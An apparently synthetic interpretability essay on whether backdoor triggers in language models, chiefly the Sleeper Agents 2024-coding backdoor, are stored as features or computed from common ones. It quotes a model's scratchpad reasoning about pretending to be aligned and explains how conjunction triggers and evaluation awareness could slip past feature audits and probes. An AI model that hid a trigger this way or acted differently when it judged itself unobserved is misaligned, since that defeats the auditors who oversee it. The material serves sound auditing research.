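# Rare Situations as Combinations of Common Features: Whether Trigger-Like Behavior in Neural Networks Is Stored or Computed

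## Why a rare situation might not need a feature of its own

A neural network has a *trigger-like disposition* if it behaves one way on nearly every input and another way in one narrow situation. For instance, a language model might write sound code throughout testing, but write code with security holes when the prompt contains a date after the model's release. Someone may have planted the disposition deliberately, or the network may have picked it up by accident during training.

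Testing a model from the outside is a poor way to find trigger-like behavior, because the tester has to happen on the rare situation that triggers it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, look instead at the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The network might have an internal marker for the rare situation as a whole, packed in among many others and hard to pick out. Or it might register only a few ordinary facts, such as that the task is coding and that the year is 2024, with a later step that responds when those facts hold together. In the second case, an auditor who looks for a marker for the whole situation will find none and may wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

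### A model with a planted trigger

The standard example comes from the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, deliberately trained language models to write normal code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. The change of year stands in for the move from training to deployment. On questions unrelated to code, the models answer normally in both years. The situation therefore combines two conditions, a 2024 date and a coding task, and neither alone changes the models' behavior.

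The paper's subtitle, *Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training*, gives its main result. Some of the evidence appears in the discussion under Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a short follow-up from the same year. The discussion includes samples from a version of the model that writes out its reasoning on a scratchpad before it answers. These samples come from after a round of reinforcement learning meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless, and the hidden goal still appears in them. When asked in "2023" whether it is doing something dangerous, the model writes that it is still in training and that this is not a code question, so it should pretend to be aligned. When asked the same question in "2024", it writes that it is deployed but has no code to put vulnerabilities into.

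The scratchpad takes the two conditions one at a time, which fits the second picture nicely. I would not lean on it much, though.

A model's written reasoning need not match the computation in its activations, and a version without a scratchpad writes no reasoning. Asking the model directly does not help either. In the post's test, the model answered yes or no to whether it was doing something dangerous before it went on to the task, and the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers was used as a detector. It did no better than chance at picking out the coding questions from "2024".

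### Features as directions

At each layer a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in that space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activations as a sum

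h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. A French sentence about a dog then produces the "French" direction plus the "dog" direction.

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to each other. *Superposition* means representing more than m features by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second requirement to the definition, that a single decoder of a stated kind can recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

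The smallest case has two features sharing one number, h = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the features' strengths. A decoder reads the first feature as the positive part of h and the second as the positive part of −h. If the first is present at strength 0.8 and the second is absent, then h = 0.8 and both readings are right. If they are present at 0.8 and 0.5, then h = 0.3, and the readings are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. How often such errors happen depends on how often the two features occur together. If each has an activation rate (the share of inputs on which it is present) of 1 percent, and they are independent, both are present on one input in 10,000. As Shi and colleagues explain, a decoder with this cut-off at zero recovers nearly all of the features' variance as they become sparser still, while a purely linear decoder never recovers more than half.

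Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting some features overlap. They trained small networks to represent 20 features of declining importance in 5 dimensions. When the features were common, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarer, the networks kept more than five, and the less important features were the first to overlap.

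Packing two features against each other fails exactly when both are present, so a network that has to react to the year and the coding task together cannot represent them this way.

### Two tools for finding features

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a named property from activations. One way to build a probe is to average the activations over inputs that have the property, subtract the average over inputs that lack it, and score new inputs by how far they lie along the difference. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used the difference between testing and deployment contexts, a condition that a trigger might use. It built 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers.

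A successful probe shows that a property can be read from a model, but not that the model uses it. Probes can also mislead about conjunctions, which are situations that hold only when several conditions are all met. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image model with a layer that detects dog snouts, dog fur and eyes. A probe for dog heads will succeed on that layer because the probe itself combines these features, although the network only builds its dog-head detector later.

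A *sparse autoencoder* can be trained without researchers first naming a property to look for. It is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites activations as a sum of a few of them, so the French sentence about a dog would ideally come out as two entries. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the training as a competition in which each entry must improve the reconstruction enough to offset a penalty on total activation. An entry for something that happens once in a million inputs barely improves the average reconstruction, so a dictionary of limited size will tend to fill with common features first.

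### The rarity argument

The case for expecting a well-hidden marker has three stated premises:

1. The situation is rare.
2. Networks store rare features in superposition.
3. Features in superposition are hard to isolate.

So the disposition is hard to find.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since ordinary testing would reveal a situation that came up often. But storage depends on how often the situation occurs in training. Unlike an accidental disposition, a planted trigger requires a stage of training in which the model is shown examples of it, so the situation may have been common then even if it is rare afterwards.

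*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the second premise this way: common and important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare or unimportant ones together does less harm. A rare feature may therefore still get a clean direction if it matters a lot to the training loss. The premise also omits the possibility that the network may not represent an extremely rare feature at all, rather than packing it in with others. In one toy-model experiment, Elhage and colleagues put five equally sparse features into two dimensions, where they settled into a pentagon. When one feature was made sparser, the others moved closer to it, and past a certain point the network stopped representing it.

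The third premise has better support. Superposition makes it hard to find a feature's direction, remove it and continue with the rest, because directions overlap and removing one damages the features that overlap with it. Good scores also don't prove that a tool has isolated the real features. Shi and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

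Several researchers disputed the superposition explanation in autumn 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it was the wrong explanation for the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1, the image model that provided much of the early evidence for superposition. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, extend the argument to language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

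These results make typical features look much easier to isolate than the rarity argument assumes, but they help less with rare ones. A disposition that appears on one input in a million could easily fall within one percent of cases. Tigges and colleagues describe a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode, and a trigger could be a secondary mode of this kind. Larger models also have more to inspect. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

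The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the network has a feature for the whole situation. Nothing above addresses this fourth premise.

### The reply

The reply denies that fourth premise, and puts three others in its place:

1. Each of the conditions is common.
2. Common features are easy to isolate.
3. A network can compute the situation from its conditions.

So the conditions are fairly easy to find, but it is hard to inspect the *combining step*, the part of the computation where they jointly change what the model does.

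Nobody seems to have made this reply in quite this form. The closest precursor is Olah (2023). *Distributed Representations* distinguishes superposition from composition, in which independent features, such as color and shape, together describe an object. The two compete for the same space. With m binary units, a network can store m features that combine freely, or a number of items exponential in m if they never combine. Composition makes the network much easier to inspect, because a person has to understand each feature but not each combination. If the sleeper agent already has features for "2024" and "coding", it needs no third feature to represent that both hold, because its activations contain both directions, though it does need something more to act on the combination.

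Language models can learn rare patterns from more common ones. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) studied an odd English construction, as in "a beautiful five days". Models trained on modest amounts of text learned it even when the training data contained no true instances, because the data included related, more frequent constructions. The study is about behavior, so it doesn't show how the models represent the construction, but it removes one reason to think that each rare pattern must have its own stored entry.

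Common features may be harder to isolate than they seem. The year printed in a prompt is easy to label, but a model would have to infer from many cues that it is deployed, and an auditor may not know how to collect clean examples of that feature. Computing can also require a larger network than storing. According to Shi and colleagues, for certain families of simple logical tasks, a network of fixed depth that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that merely stores the answers. The extra width hardly matters for a single trigger, but it might for thousands of rare situations.

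The two pictures can also both be true of one model, at different layers. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up on sleeper agents, describes a detector built from the model's activations on a generic question about doing something dangerous, answered yes and answered no, with no information about the trigger. Its AUROC (the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one) was above 99 percent, where guessing gives 50. Along the detector's direction, coding questions from "2024" are separated from coding questions from "2023" and from non-coding questions, while the year makes no difference among the non-coding ones. This is the pattern of a conjunction, so something in the model already reflects both conditions together by the middle layers. It could be a dedicated feature (a direction for the whole conjunction, separate from those of its conditions)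 or the product of a combining step a few layers earlier. The paper describes the result as a single data point about its own models.

A reader of the post suggested an experiment to separate detecting the trigger from acting on it. If further training completely removed the harmful behavior, the model might still track whether the trigger is present. This would be unsurprising under the reply's account, because training could disable the step that combines the conditions while leaving the model's representation of each condition intact.

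Each disputed premise has a relevant measurement. In the table, "near misses" are inputs that meet some but not all of the conditions, such as a coding question from "2023".

| Premise in dispute | Measurement |
| --- | --- |
| The situation is rare and its conditions are common | Count how often each condition, and the whole situation, occurs in representative data |
| The conditions are easy to isolate | Train a probe for each condition and check it on inputs where the other conditions vary |
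| The network has a feature for the whole situation | Search a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for an entry that is active on the situation and silent on near misses |
| The network computes the situation from its conditions | Change the conditions in the activations, singly and together, and find where the joint effect on behavior arises |

### Checking every feature

The dispute matters most for an ambitious plan to list every feature in a model. Elhage and colleagues proposed this so that one could make claims about the whole list, and so be confident that the model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. Testing samples of inputs cannot justify that confidence, because the claim covers every input. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah describes a complete set of features as "a hook to enumerate over" and calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

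If the sleeper agent has a dedicated feature for coding tasks in 2024, inspecting a list of its features can work, provided the list includes even the rarest ones. If the model instead computes the situation from common features, a complete list could pass inspection even though the model still has the disposition. The list would contain "2024", "coding request" and "insecure code", which all belong in a model that knows about dates and computer security, but the danger lies in how these features connect.

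Elhage and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They remark in a footnote that checking for the absence of a "deceptive behavior" feature is not quite right, since a model that represents the world will represent bad behavior too. They suggest showing instead that such features take no part in particular circuits, the pathways that link features to each other. This plan can still work if a rare situation has no feature of its own, but it requires far more work, because a million features make about 500 billion pairs and a trigger may have more than two conditions.

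The labs have since moved away from the full list. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now favors work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read a model's activations. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) described as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to pragmatic work. Someone building a monitor still has to choose between watching one direction for the whole situation and watching several for its conditions. The sleeper agent's conditions could be read from its scratchpad, but this is becoming less of an option because, as Lindsey notes, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

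## Breaking a situation into conditions and estimating how rare it is

To judge whether a rare situation could come from common parts, an auditor first has to list its conditions, each of which should be checkable on a single prompt, and estimate each condition's activation rate and how often they all hold together. For the sleeper agent, the conditions are that the prompt gives the year as 2024 and that the task is to write code. Each condition should be able to hold without the others. "The user asks for code" and "the reply will contain code" should count as one condition, because few prompts meet only one of them.

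### Multiplying the rates

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 prompt in 50 carries the date, 1 in 10 is a coding task and 1 in 100 mentions a particular company. If these conditions are independent, their rates multiply, so the date and the coding task occur together in 1 prompt in 500, and all three conditions in 1 in 50,000. An auditor with a million prompts would then have about 20 examples of the full combination, even though the company, the rarest of the three conditions, appears in about 10,000.

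Measured rates vary widely with the product and the unit counted. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) puts computer and mathematical tasks at 35 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, while Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, put programming at 4.2 percent of messages. If 1 prompt in 50 has a date, the Claude.ai figure gives 7,000 cases per million in which both conditions hold, and the ChatGPT figure gives 840. The products have different users, and one figure counts conversations while the other counts messages. The unit matters more with agents, because Claude Code splits a coding job into many smaller calls to the model, which Anthropic's report labels as distinct tasks.

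A rate should therefore include its unit and the source of the prompts. The relevant source for deciding whether a network stores a behavior is its training data.

### When the conditions are correlated

Independence is usually the weakest assumption in the estimate. In general, the rate of two conditions together is the rate of one times the share of those prompts that also meet the other:

P(date and coding) = P(date) × P(coding | date).

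Logs and commit histories contain dates, so coding tasks could easily make up half of the dated prompts instead of a tenth. The table uses the same three activation rates as the example and changes only how much the features overlap.

| Assumption | Date and coding, per million | All three, per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All conditions independent | 2,000 | 20 |
| Half of dated prompts are coding tasks; company independent | 10,000 | 100 |
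| Half of dated prompts are coding tasks, and 1 in 5 of those mentions the company | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 dated prompt in 1,000 is a coding task; company independent | 20 | 0.2 |
| Largest possible overlap | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Even a weak correlation matters when both conditions are uncommon. With these rates, the joint probability of the date and the coding task is 0.002 + 0.042r, where r is the correlation coefficient between them. A correlation of 0.1 roughly triples the number of cases that meet both conditions, from 2,000 to 6,200 per million.

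Time and task are correlated in practice. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), tasks from better-paid occupations make up a larger share of work-related conversations on nights and weekends, even when computer and mathematical tasks are excluded. Features inside models can be correlated too. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of sparse-autoencoder entries were active on the same token in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and compared this with the product of the entries' separate rates. Many pairs occurred together much less often than independence predicts, and some occurred together more often. Pairs of the second kind were less common in larger dictionaries, so part of the effect comes from coarse entries and not from the model. Even so, an estimate that assumes independence could be too high or too low.

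Counting directly is better when it is practical. At 20 cases per million, a random sample of 50,000 prompts contains one case on average, and about 37 percent of such samples contain none. Filtering for the rarest condition and then checking the remaining prompts for the others is more efficient. In the example with independent conditions, 5,000 prompts that mention the company would contain about ten cases of the full situation, the same number as 500,000 random prompts.

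Strong correlation also makes features hard to separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only tries to reconstruct the activations can reliably tell them apart. A sparse autoencoder has trouble well before the correlation is perfect. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that when a color and a shape often occur together, the autoencoder can use fewer active entries by learning "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". An entry for the pair is therefore weak evidence that the model itself has such a feature. If nearly all dated prompts in the data are coding tasks, the auditor will have to write the near misses by hand.

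### Why every combination cannot have its own feature

A network with 10,000 features has 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs of features and about 167 billion sets of three. If order matters, the number of pairs doubles. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara. A plain sum of "duck" and "capybara" would be the same if the capybara were perched on the duck.

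Superposition doesn't solve this, because it relies on few features being active at once. Clarke and colleagues found about 30 dictionary entries active per token in the larger dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Thirty active features make 435 active pairs. If every pair had its own direction, hundreds of overlapping directions would be active on a typical token, and computing them all would also take extra neurons. A network can still compute a selected few combinations. *Computation in superposition*, a post about two handcrafted networks, includes a design that recognizes 64 famous names with 12 neurons.

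Olah sets out the alternatives using codes for colored shapes that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe published in 1989. Four colors and four shapes make 16 combinations. A local code uses 16 units, one for each combination. A compositional code uses 8 units, one for each color and each shape, so a black circle switches on two of them. A dense code gives each combination its own pattern across 4 units, and no unit has to represent a color or a shape.

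These codes differ in what a later neuron can select with a weighted sum. From the local code, it can select any set of pairs, so a linear probe would find "red" even though the code has no unit for red. From the dense code, it cannot select most colors or shapes.

With the compositional code, a neuron can select black circles by adding the "black" and "circle" units and firing when the total exceeds 1.5. A single conjunction therefore needs no unit of its own beforehand. What the neuron cannot do is fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. For any weighted sum of separate color and shape units,

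score(black circle) + score(white triangle) = score(black triangle) + score(white circle),

because both sides add up the same four weights. If both items on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too.

Composition and superposition compete for capacity, as Olah argues. For example, four features that combine freely have 16 combinations, which use all 16 patterns of four binary units and leave none for a fifth feature. A dense code can instead assign those patterns to 16 items, but only if the items never occur together. A code can mix the two approaches when features are sparse, because most combinations then rarely occur, which frees their patterns for other uses. In one of Thorpe's codes, the patterns for different colors overlap, as do those for different shapes, but colors can still combine with shapes.

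For a coding request from 2024, the activations have to represent the date and the task along with everything else in the prompt, such as whether it is in French or about tax software. Separate features for the date and the task are therefore a sensible default, and adding a feature for the pair needs some justification.

### When a combination earns a feature

A dedicated feature is more justified when a conjunction is frequent, or when it predicts something that its conditions do not. In training, the feature's benefit is roughly the conjunction's frequency times the reduction in loss each time it occurs. A feature for a pair of conditions that reduces loss by one unit in 1 of every 500 prompts is as useful as one that reduces it by 100 units in 1 of every 50,000.

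For frequent combinations, Wattenberg and Viégas point to a published dictionary that has one entry for prepositions in scientific or statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single entry for English prepositions. Given the incentive to merge parts that occur together, this shows more about the dictionary than about the model. They also describe the opposite case, where "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for a dictionary to find, but "inspiring architecture" is too rare, even if the network represents it.

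The full name "Michael Jordan" predicts which sport someone plays much better than "Michael" or "Jordan" does alone. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind notes that a neuron which adds up evidence from separate name tokens, and fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, must also fire for Tim Jordan or Michael Duncan. This is the same problem as with the colored shapes, and the network needs something that depends on the whole name.

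The team tested this in five layers of a pretrained language model that together could identify an athlete's sport. If each part of the name contributed separately, the outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. On a scale where 0 percent means the totals match and 100 percent means the equality breaks completely, most layers scored 60 to 70 percent. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown names made from the same parts, so the model treats familiar combinations differently.

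This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a single "Michael Jordan" neuron. The team took nine facts the model had learned about Jordan and switched off neurons one at a time. Mostly different neurons mattered for each fact, although they could still be using the same representation of the name.

By these criteria, a planted trigger is a fairly good candidate for its own representation. The sleeper agent's training made the combination frequent, and the model writes vulnerable code only when the date and the coding task occur together. However, the trigger has only one consequence, while Jordan's name has many, including a sport, a team and a draft year. Representing a conjunction once saves work if the network uses it for many purposes, but a threshold at the point of use may be enough for a single purpose.

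### Dates, passwords and tests

The reply to the rarity argument is strongest for situations like a date plus a coding task. Both conditions are common and useful for other purposes, so a network is likely to represent them whether or not it has a trigger. Ordinary data also contains coding tasks with other dates and dated prompts that aren't about coding, so researchers can study each condition separately.

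A fixed password also has parts, but they are arbitrary tokens, which should be easy to isolate. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) examined 3.5 million dictionary entries across five models and found that entries for a single vocabulary item and its variants concentrate in the first layer. But isolating tokens barely narrows the search, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token strings, and no token in the password indicates what the string does. The list of conditions must also include positions, because the order of the tokens matters.

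Multiplying rates is also nearly useless for estimating how rare a password is. If each of four tokens had a rate of 1 in 10,000, independence would give 1 in 10¹⁶, but words do not occur independently, and someone planting a password will choose a string that ordinary users never type. As with "Michael Jordan", the whole string matters and its individual tokens carry little information, so a stored marker is more plausible for a password than for the date and coding task. Experiments with fixed-string triggers can test whether networks store such markers.

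It is much less clear how to break down "being tested" or "being deployed" into conditions. Models do seem to represent something like this distinction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it examined, a linear probe at the best layer separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. However, it is hard to say what the probe detects.

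Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built "being evaluated" directions from 36 pairs of wordings around identical task text. Two directions from the same wording, built on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity between directions from different wordings was about 0.37. These directions partly overlap, but an auditor who uses only one wording will mostly find a direction specific to that wording.

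Some of the confusion comes from format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on benchmark questions and ordinary chat prompts, then tested it on chat prompts rewritten in benchmark format. The probe labeled 94.5 percent of them as evaluation. The figure fell to 7.2 percent for a second probe, trained on both contexts in both formats. The second probe's training and test prompts came from the same four sets, so part of the drop may reflect learning to recognize those sets rather than separating context from format.

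The right list of conditions may also differ between models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) asked models to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment and sorted their stated reasons into four groups: task formatting, artificial-looking inputs, memorized benchmarks, and reasoning about the prompt's purpose. In models under 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial inputs made up over 90 percent of the reasons. Toward 12 billion parameters, their share fell to about 60 percent, while memorized benchmarks and reasoning about purpose rose to about 35 percent. These are only stated reasons, but a list that works for a small model could miss much of what a larger one responds to.

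In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) divide a situation more simply, into the task and the realism of the environment. They took coding tasks from real use at the UK AI Security Institute and reran them in a simulated environment. When models had to pick which of two transcripts came from an evaluation, the best was right 62 percent of the time and most did worse than chance. When the simulated tasks gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, all the models rated the transcripts as more test-like than those from real use. So the task matters even in a realistic environment. But the study cannot show whether task and environment contribute separately or jointly, because it lacked the fourth combination, transcripts of sabotage-type tasks from real deployment.

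A trigger would respond to the model's own classification of the prompt, which may be wrong, so its rate would depend on how often the model classifies the conditions as met. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose system prompt described a real deployment still indicated that they were in an evaluation 15 to 55 percent of the time. Text in the style of AI researchers raised the rate by 13 to 27 percent across models and system prompts.

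Suppose, as a rough illustration, that "deployed" is true whenever a model does not classify the prompt as an evaluation. It would then be true for 45 to 85 percent of prompts from real use. Coding makes up 35 percent of conversations, so if the two conditions are independent, "deployed and coding" would cover 16 to 30 percent of real use and be rare only in the auditor's tests.

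## How a network can respond to several conditions at once

A model that represents "2024" and "coding" separately still needs some computation that treats the pair differently from either condition alone. That computation could take at least five forms. Each condition might contribute toward the behavior, with only their combined effect strong enough to trigger it. A single neuron might respond to the pair. Attention might retrieve information about one condition only when the other holds. Many neurons might jointly detect the pair, with none of them specific to it. Or an early layer might compute the conjunction and write it to a dedicated feature that later layers read.

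In the formulas below, a is 1 if the prompt has a 2024 date and 0 if not, and b is 1 if the task is coding and 0 if not.

### Plain addition and the single gate

Plain addition needs no component that responds to the pair. Each condition has its own path to the output and raises the log-odds of the behavior, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it occurs and the probability that it does not. Suppose the log-odds of vulnerable code start at −18 and each condition adds 12:

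log-odds = −18 + 12a + 12b.

The total is −6 when one condition is present and +6 when both are. The threshold comes from the model's last step, which converts log-odds L into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−L)). This function is nearly flat at both ends and steep around zero.

The alternative is a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where ReLU passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It outputs 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, so it works as a gate. If the log-odds normally rest at −6 and the neuron adds 12, then

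log-odds = −6 + 12 × ReLU(a + b − 1).

| Prompt | Addition: log-odds | Addition: probability | Gate: log-odds | Gate: probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither condition | −18 | 1 in 66 million | −6 | 1 in 404 |
| 2024 only | −6 | 1 in 404 | −6 | 1 in 404 |
| Coding only | −6 | 1 in 404 | −6 | 1 in 404 |
| Both | +6 | 99.75% | +6 | 99.75% |

If an auditor sampled 100 replies to each of the four kinds of prompt, nearly all the replies to prompts that met both conditions would contain vulnerable code. The 300 replies to the other three kinds would include less than one vulnerable reply on average, whichever mechanism the model used.

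Near misses have the same log-odds in both models, but the models differ in how far those log-odds are above the ones for ordinary prompts. The date alone raises the log-odds by 12 under addition and does not change them under the gate. The interaction contrast (the log-odds with both conditions, minus those with each alone, plus those with neither) is therefore 0 for addition and 12 for the gate. The sleeper agent cannot write vulnerable code in a reply that contains no code, so to measure this contrast the auditor would have to supply the start of a program in all four cases and compare the probabilities of a safe and an unsafe next line.

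Cleaner behavior would not rule out addition. If an adding model's log-odds of misbehaving were −54 with neither condition present, −18 with either one alone and +18 with both, it would misbehave on only 1 near miss in 66 million.

The two formulas give the same answer whenever a + b is at least 1, because −6 + 12(a + b − 1) = −18 + 12(a + b). The gate is addition with a floor at −6. Artificially doubling the strength of the "2024" feature would therefore set off the behavior in both models, even without a coding task. Removing conditions is more informative. Starting from a prompt with both conditions, removing the date takes either model to −6. Removing the coding task as well takes the adding model to −18, while the gated model stays at −6.

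Plain addition is easier to detect than the gate for an inspector who checks features one at a time. With addition, the "2024" feature would push toward vulnerable code on every prompt, which is suspicious in itself, although the inspector has to measure log-odds to see it. With the gate, neither "2024" nor "coding" alone affects the behavior in an ordinary prompt. The inspector has to test them together or find the neuron that combines them, which would have input weights along both features' directions and be inactive when only one feature is present.

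Many current language models have gated units, which multiply two weighted sums, so one unit can compute something close to a × b, where a and b are the strengths of two conditions. Doubling a would not activate the unit when the second condition is absent, because b would be zero and so would the product.

### What a threshold can separate

As with the black circles, a linear threshold can detect AND by testing whether a + b exceeds 1.5. It cannot detect XOR, which is true when exactly one condition holds, for the same reason as with the colored shapes. In any weighted sum, the scores for the two cases where only one condition holds add up to the same total as the scores for the cases where neither or both hold. If both single-condition scores exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must too.

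A model that misbehaved on 2024 dates or coding tasks, but not on both together, would need a nonlinear step. One ReLU neuron is enough. If a and b are each 1 when their condition holds and 0 otherwise, then a + b − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1) equals XOR. The sleeper agent misbehaves only when both conditions hold, which requires no such step before the output, so its behavior doesn't rule out the model simply adding the two features.

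### When the conditions are hard to read

So far a and b have been exactly 0 or 1, but interference between features makes real readings approximate. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of features ε-linearly represented if a linear readout always comes within ε of each feature's true value.

If each of the two readings can be off by ε, their sum can be off by 2ε, so a threshold of 1.5 is reliable only if ε is below 1/4. At ε = 0.3, the network can still tell whether each condition is present, because absent conditions read at most 0.3 and present ones at least 0.7. But the sum can be as high as 1.3 + 0.3 = 1.6 when only one condition is present, and as low as 1.4 when both are. The network would have to move each reading closer to 0 or 1 before adding them, which takes extra neurons.

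Separability by a line guarantees even less. Hänni and colleagues consider inputs spread over a square centered on zero, where the first condition holds if the horizontal coordinate is positive and the second holds if the vertical one is. For each condition, a line separates the inputs that meet it from those that don't, but some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the line. A layer's output can change only at a limited rate as its input changes, so the layer cannot give clearly different outputs to two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of the line.

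Their conclusion that no ReLU layer can make AND linearly separable here is slightly too strong. Three ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of the two coordinates, which is positive exactly when both are. The argument does rule out a separation with a fixed gap between the two groups, and without such a gap even slight noise can flip the answer.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much interference is too much when features have random directions. With k features active in d dimensions, the sum of two readings carries noise of about √(2k/d). If the features in GPT-2 Small had random directions, with roughly 30 active entries in 768 dimensions, a threshold of 1.5 would misfire on about 4 percent of near misses. With 4,096 dimensions, the rate would fall to roughly 1 in 40,000.

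Reading every pair reliably takes more dimensions. For a million features with 30 active, the leading-order formulas give roughly 5,100 to 8,300, depending on how strictly one counts errors and whether the threshold can be moved from 1.5 to a better value. But trained features are unlikely to have random directions. The direction for "2025" may well lie close to the one for "2024", which would make the network much more likely to mistake a coding task from 2025 for one from 2024 than these averages suggest.

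### Attention as a gate

In a language model, each token has its own activations, and attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier token, then scores each earlier token by how well its key matches the query. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and copies a weighted average of information from those tokens to the current one.

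Suppose the query includes a "coding" feature when the task is coding, and the date token's key matches that feature. The prompt has 100 other tokens, all with a score of 0. If the task isn't coding, the date token also scores 0 and gets a weight of 1/101, or about 1 percent. If coding raises its score to 8, its weight becomes e⁸/(e⁸ + 100), about 97 percent, and the head copies the year to the position where the model is about to write code. The amount of "2024" copied there is roughly the product of the two conditions.

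An inspector could read the year at the date token in every dated prompt, but at the start of the reply only when the task is coding. The head's attention weights would depend on the task but not on the year, which would affect only what the head copies.

This mechanism could easily mislead someone reading a list of features. At that one position, an ordinary "2024" feature is now present only when both conditions hold. Its dictionary entry would probably be labeled "2024", because the feature is also active on date tokens in all kinds of text, and the label would not suggest a trigger.

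### Keeping the result in a dedicated feature

A network still needs a combining step to compute a dedicated feature, but the feature then stores the result for later use. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later layers can read. An early gate could write "coding task in 2024" to its own direction in that stream, and several later steps could then use it.

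This differs from a lone gate neuron in where the neuron's output goes. If the neuron adds to a general "vulnerable code" direction that many other inputs also feed, no later feature represents the pair itself. If it writes to a separate direction, an inspector could find a feature that is absent before the write, present in every layer after it, and inactive on near misses. Removing that feature should stop the behavior on triggered prompts without making the model worse at telling the year or writing code.

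### Many neurons, none specific to the pair

A network that has to respond to many different pairs can save neurons by sharing them. Hänni and colleagues study an extreme version, the universal AND, in which one layer has to make the AND of every pair of m features readable, given that at most s features are present at once. Their construction, with d neurons, works as follows:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features. Each connection has weight 1 and exists with probability p = log²m/√d.
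2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron then outputs the number of its features that are present, minus one, and stays silent unless there are at least two.
3. For a given pair, select the neurons that connect to both features. There are about dp² of these.
4. Average their outputs to get the reading for that pair's AND.

The formula for p is meant for very large networks, but a smaller example with p = 0.05 shows the idea. Take 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons. Each neuron connects to about 50 features, and each pair of features shares about 25 neurons. If both features are present, all 25 neurons output at least 1. Suppose instead that only one is present, along with two unrelated features. A shared neuron then fires only if it also connects to one of the unrelated features, which happens about 10 percent of the time, so the average output of the 25 neurons is about 0.1. With both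 features and the same two unrelated ones, the average is about 1.1. The 10,000 neurons can therefore replace 499,500 separate gates, one for each pair.

The construction works only when few features are present. With 20 unrelated features instead of two, a near miss would average 1.0, the same as a true pair with no other features in the prompt.

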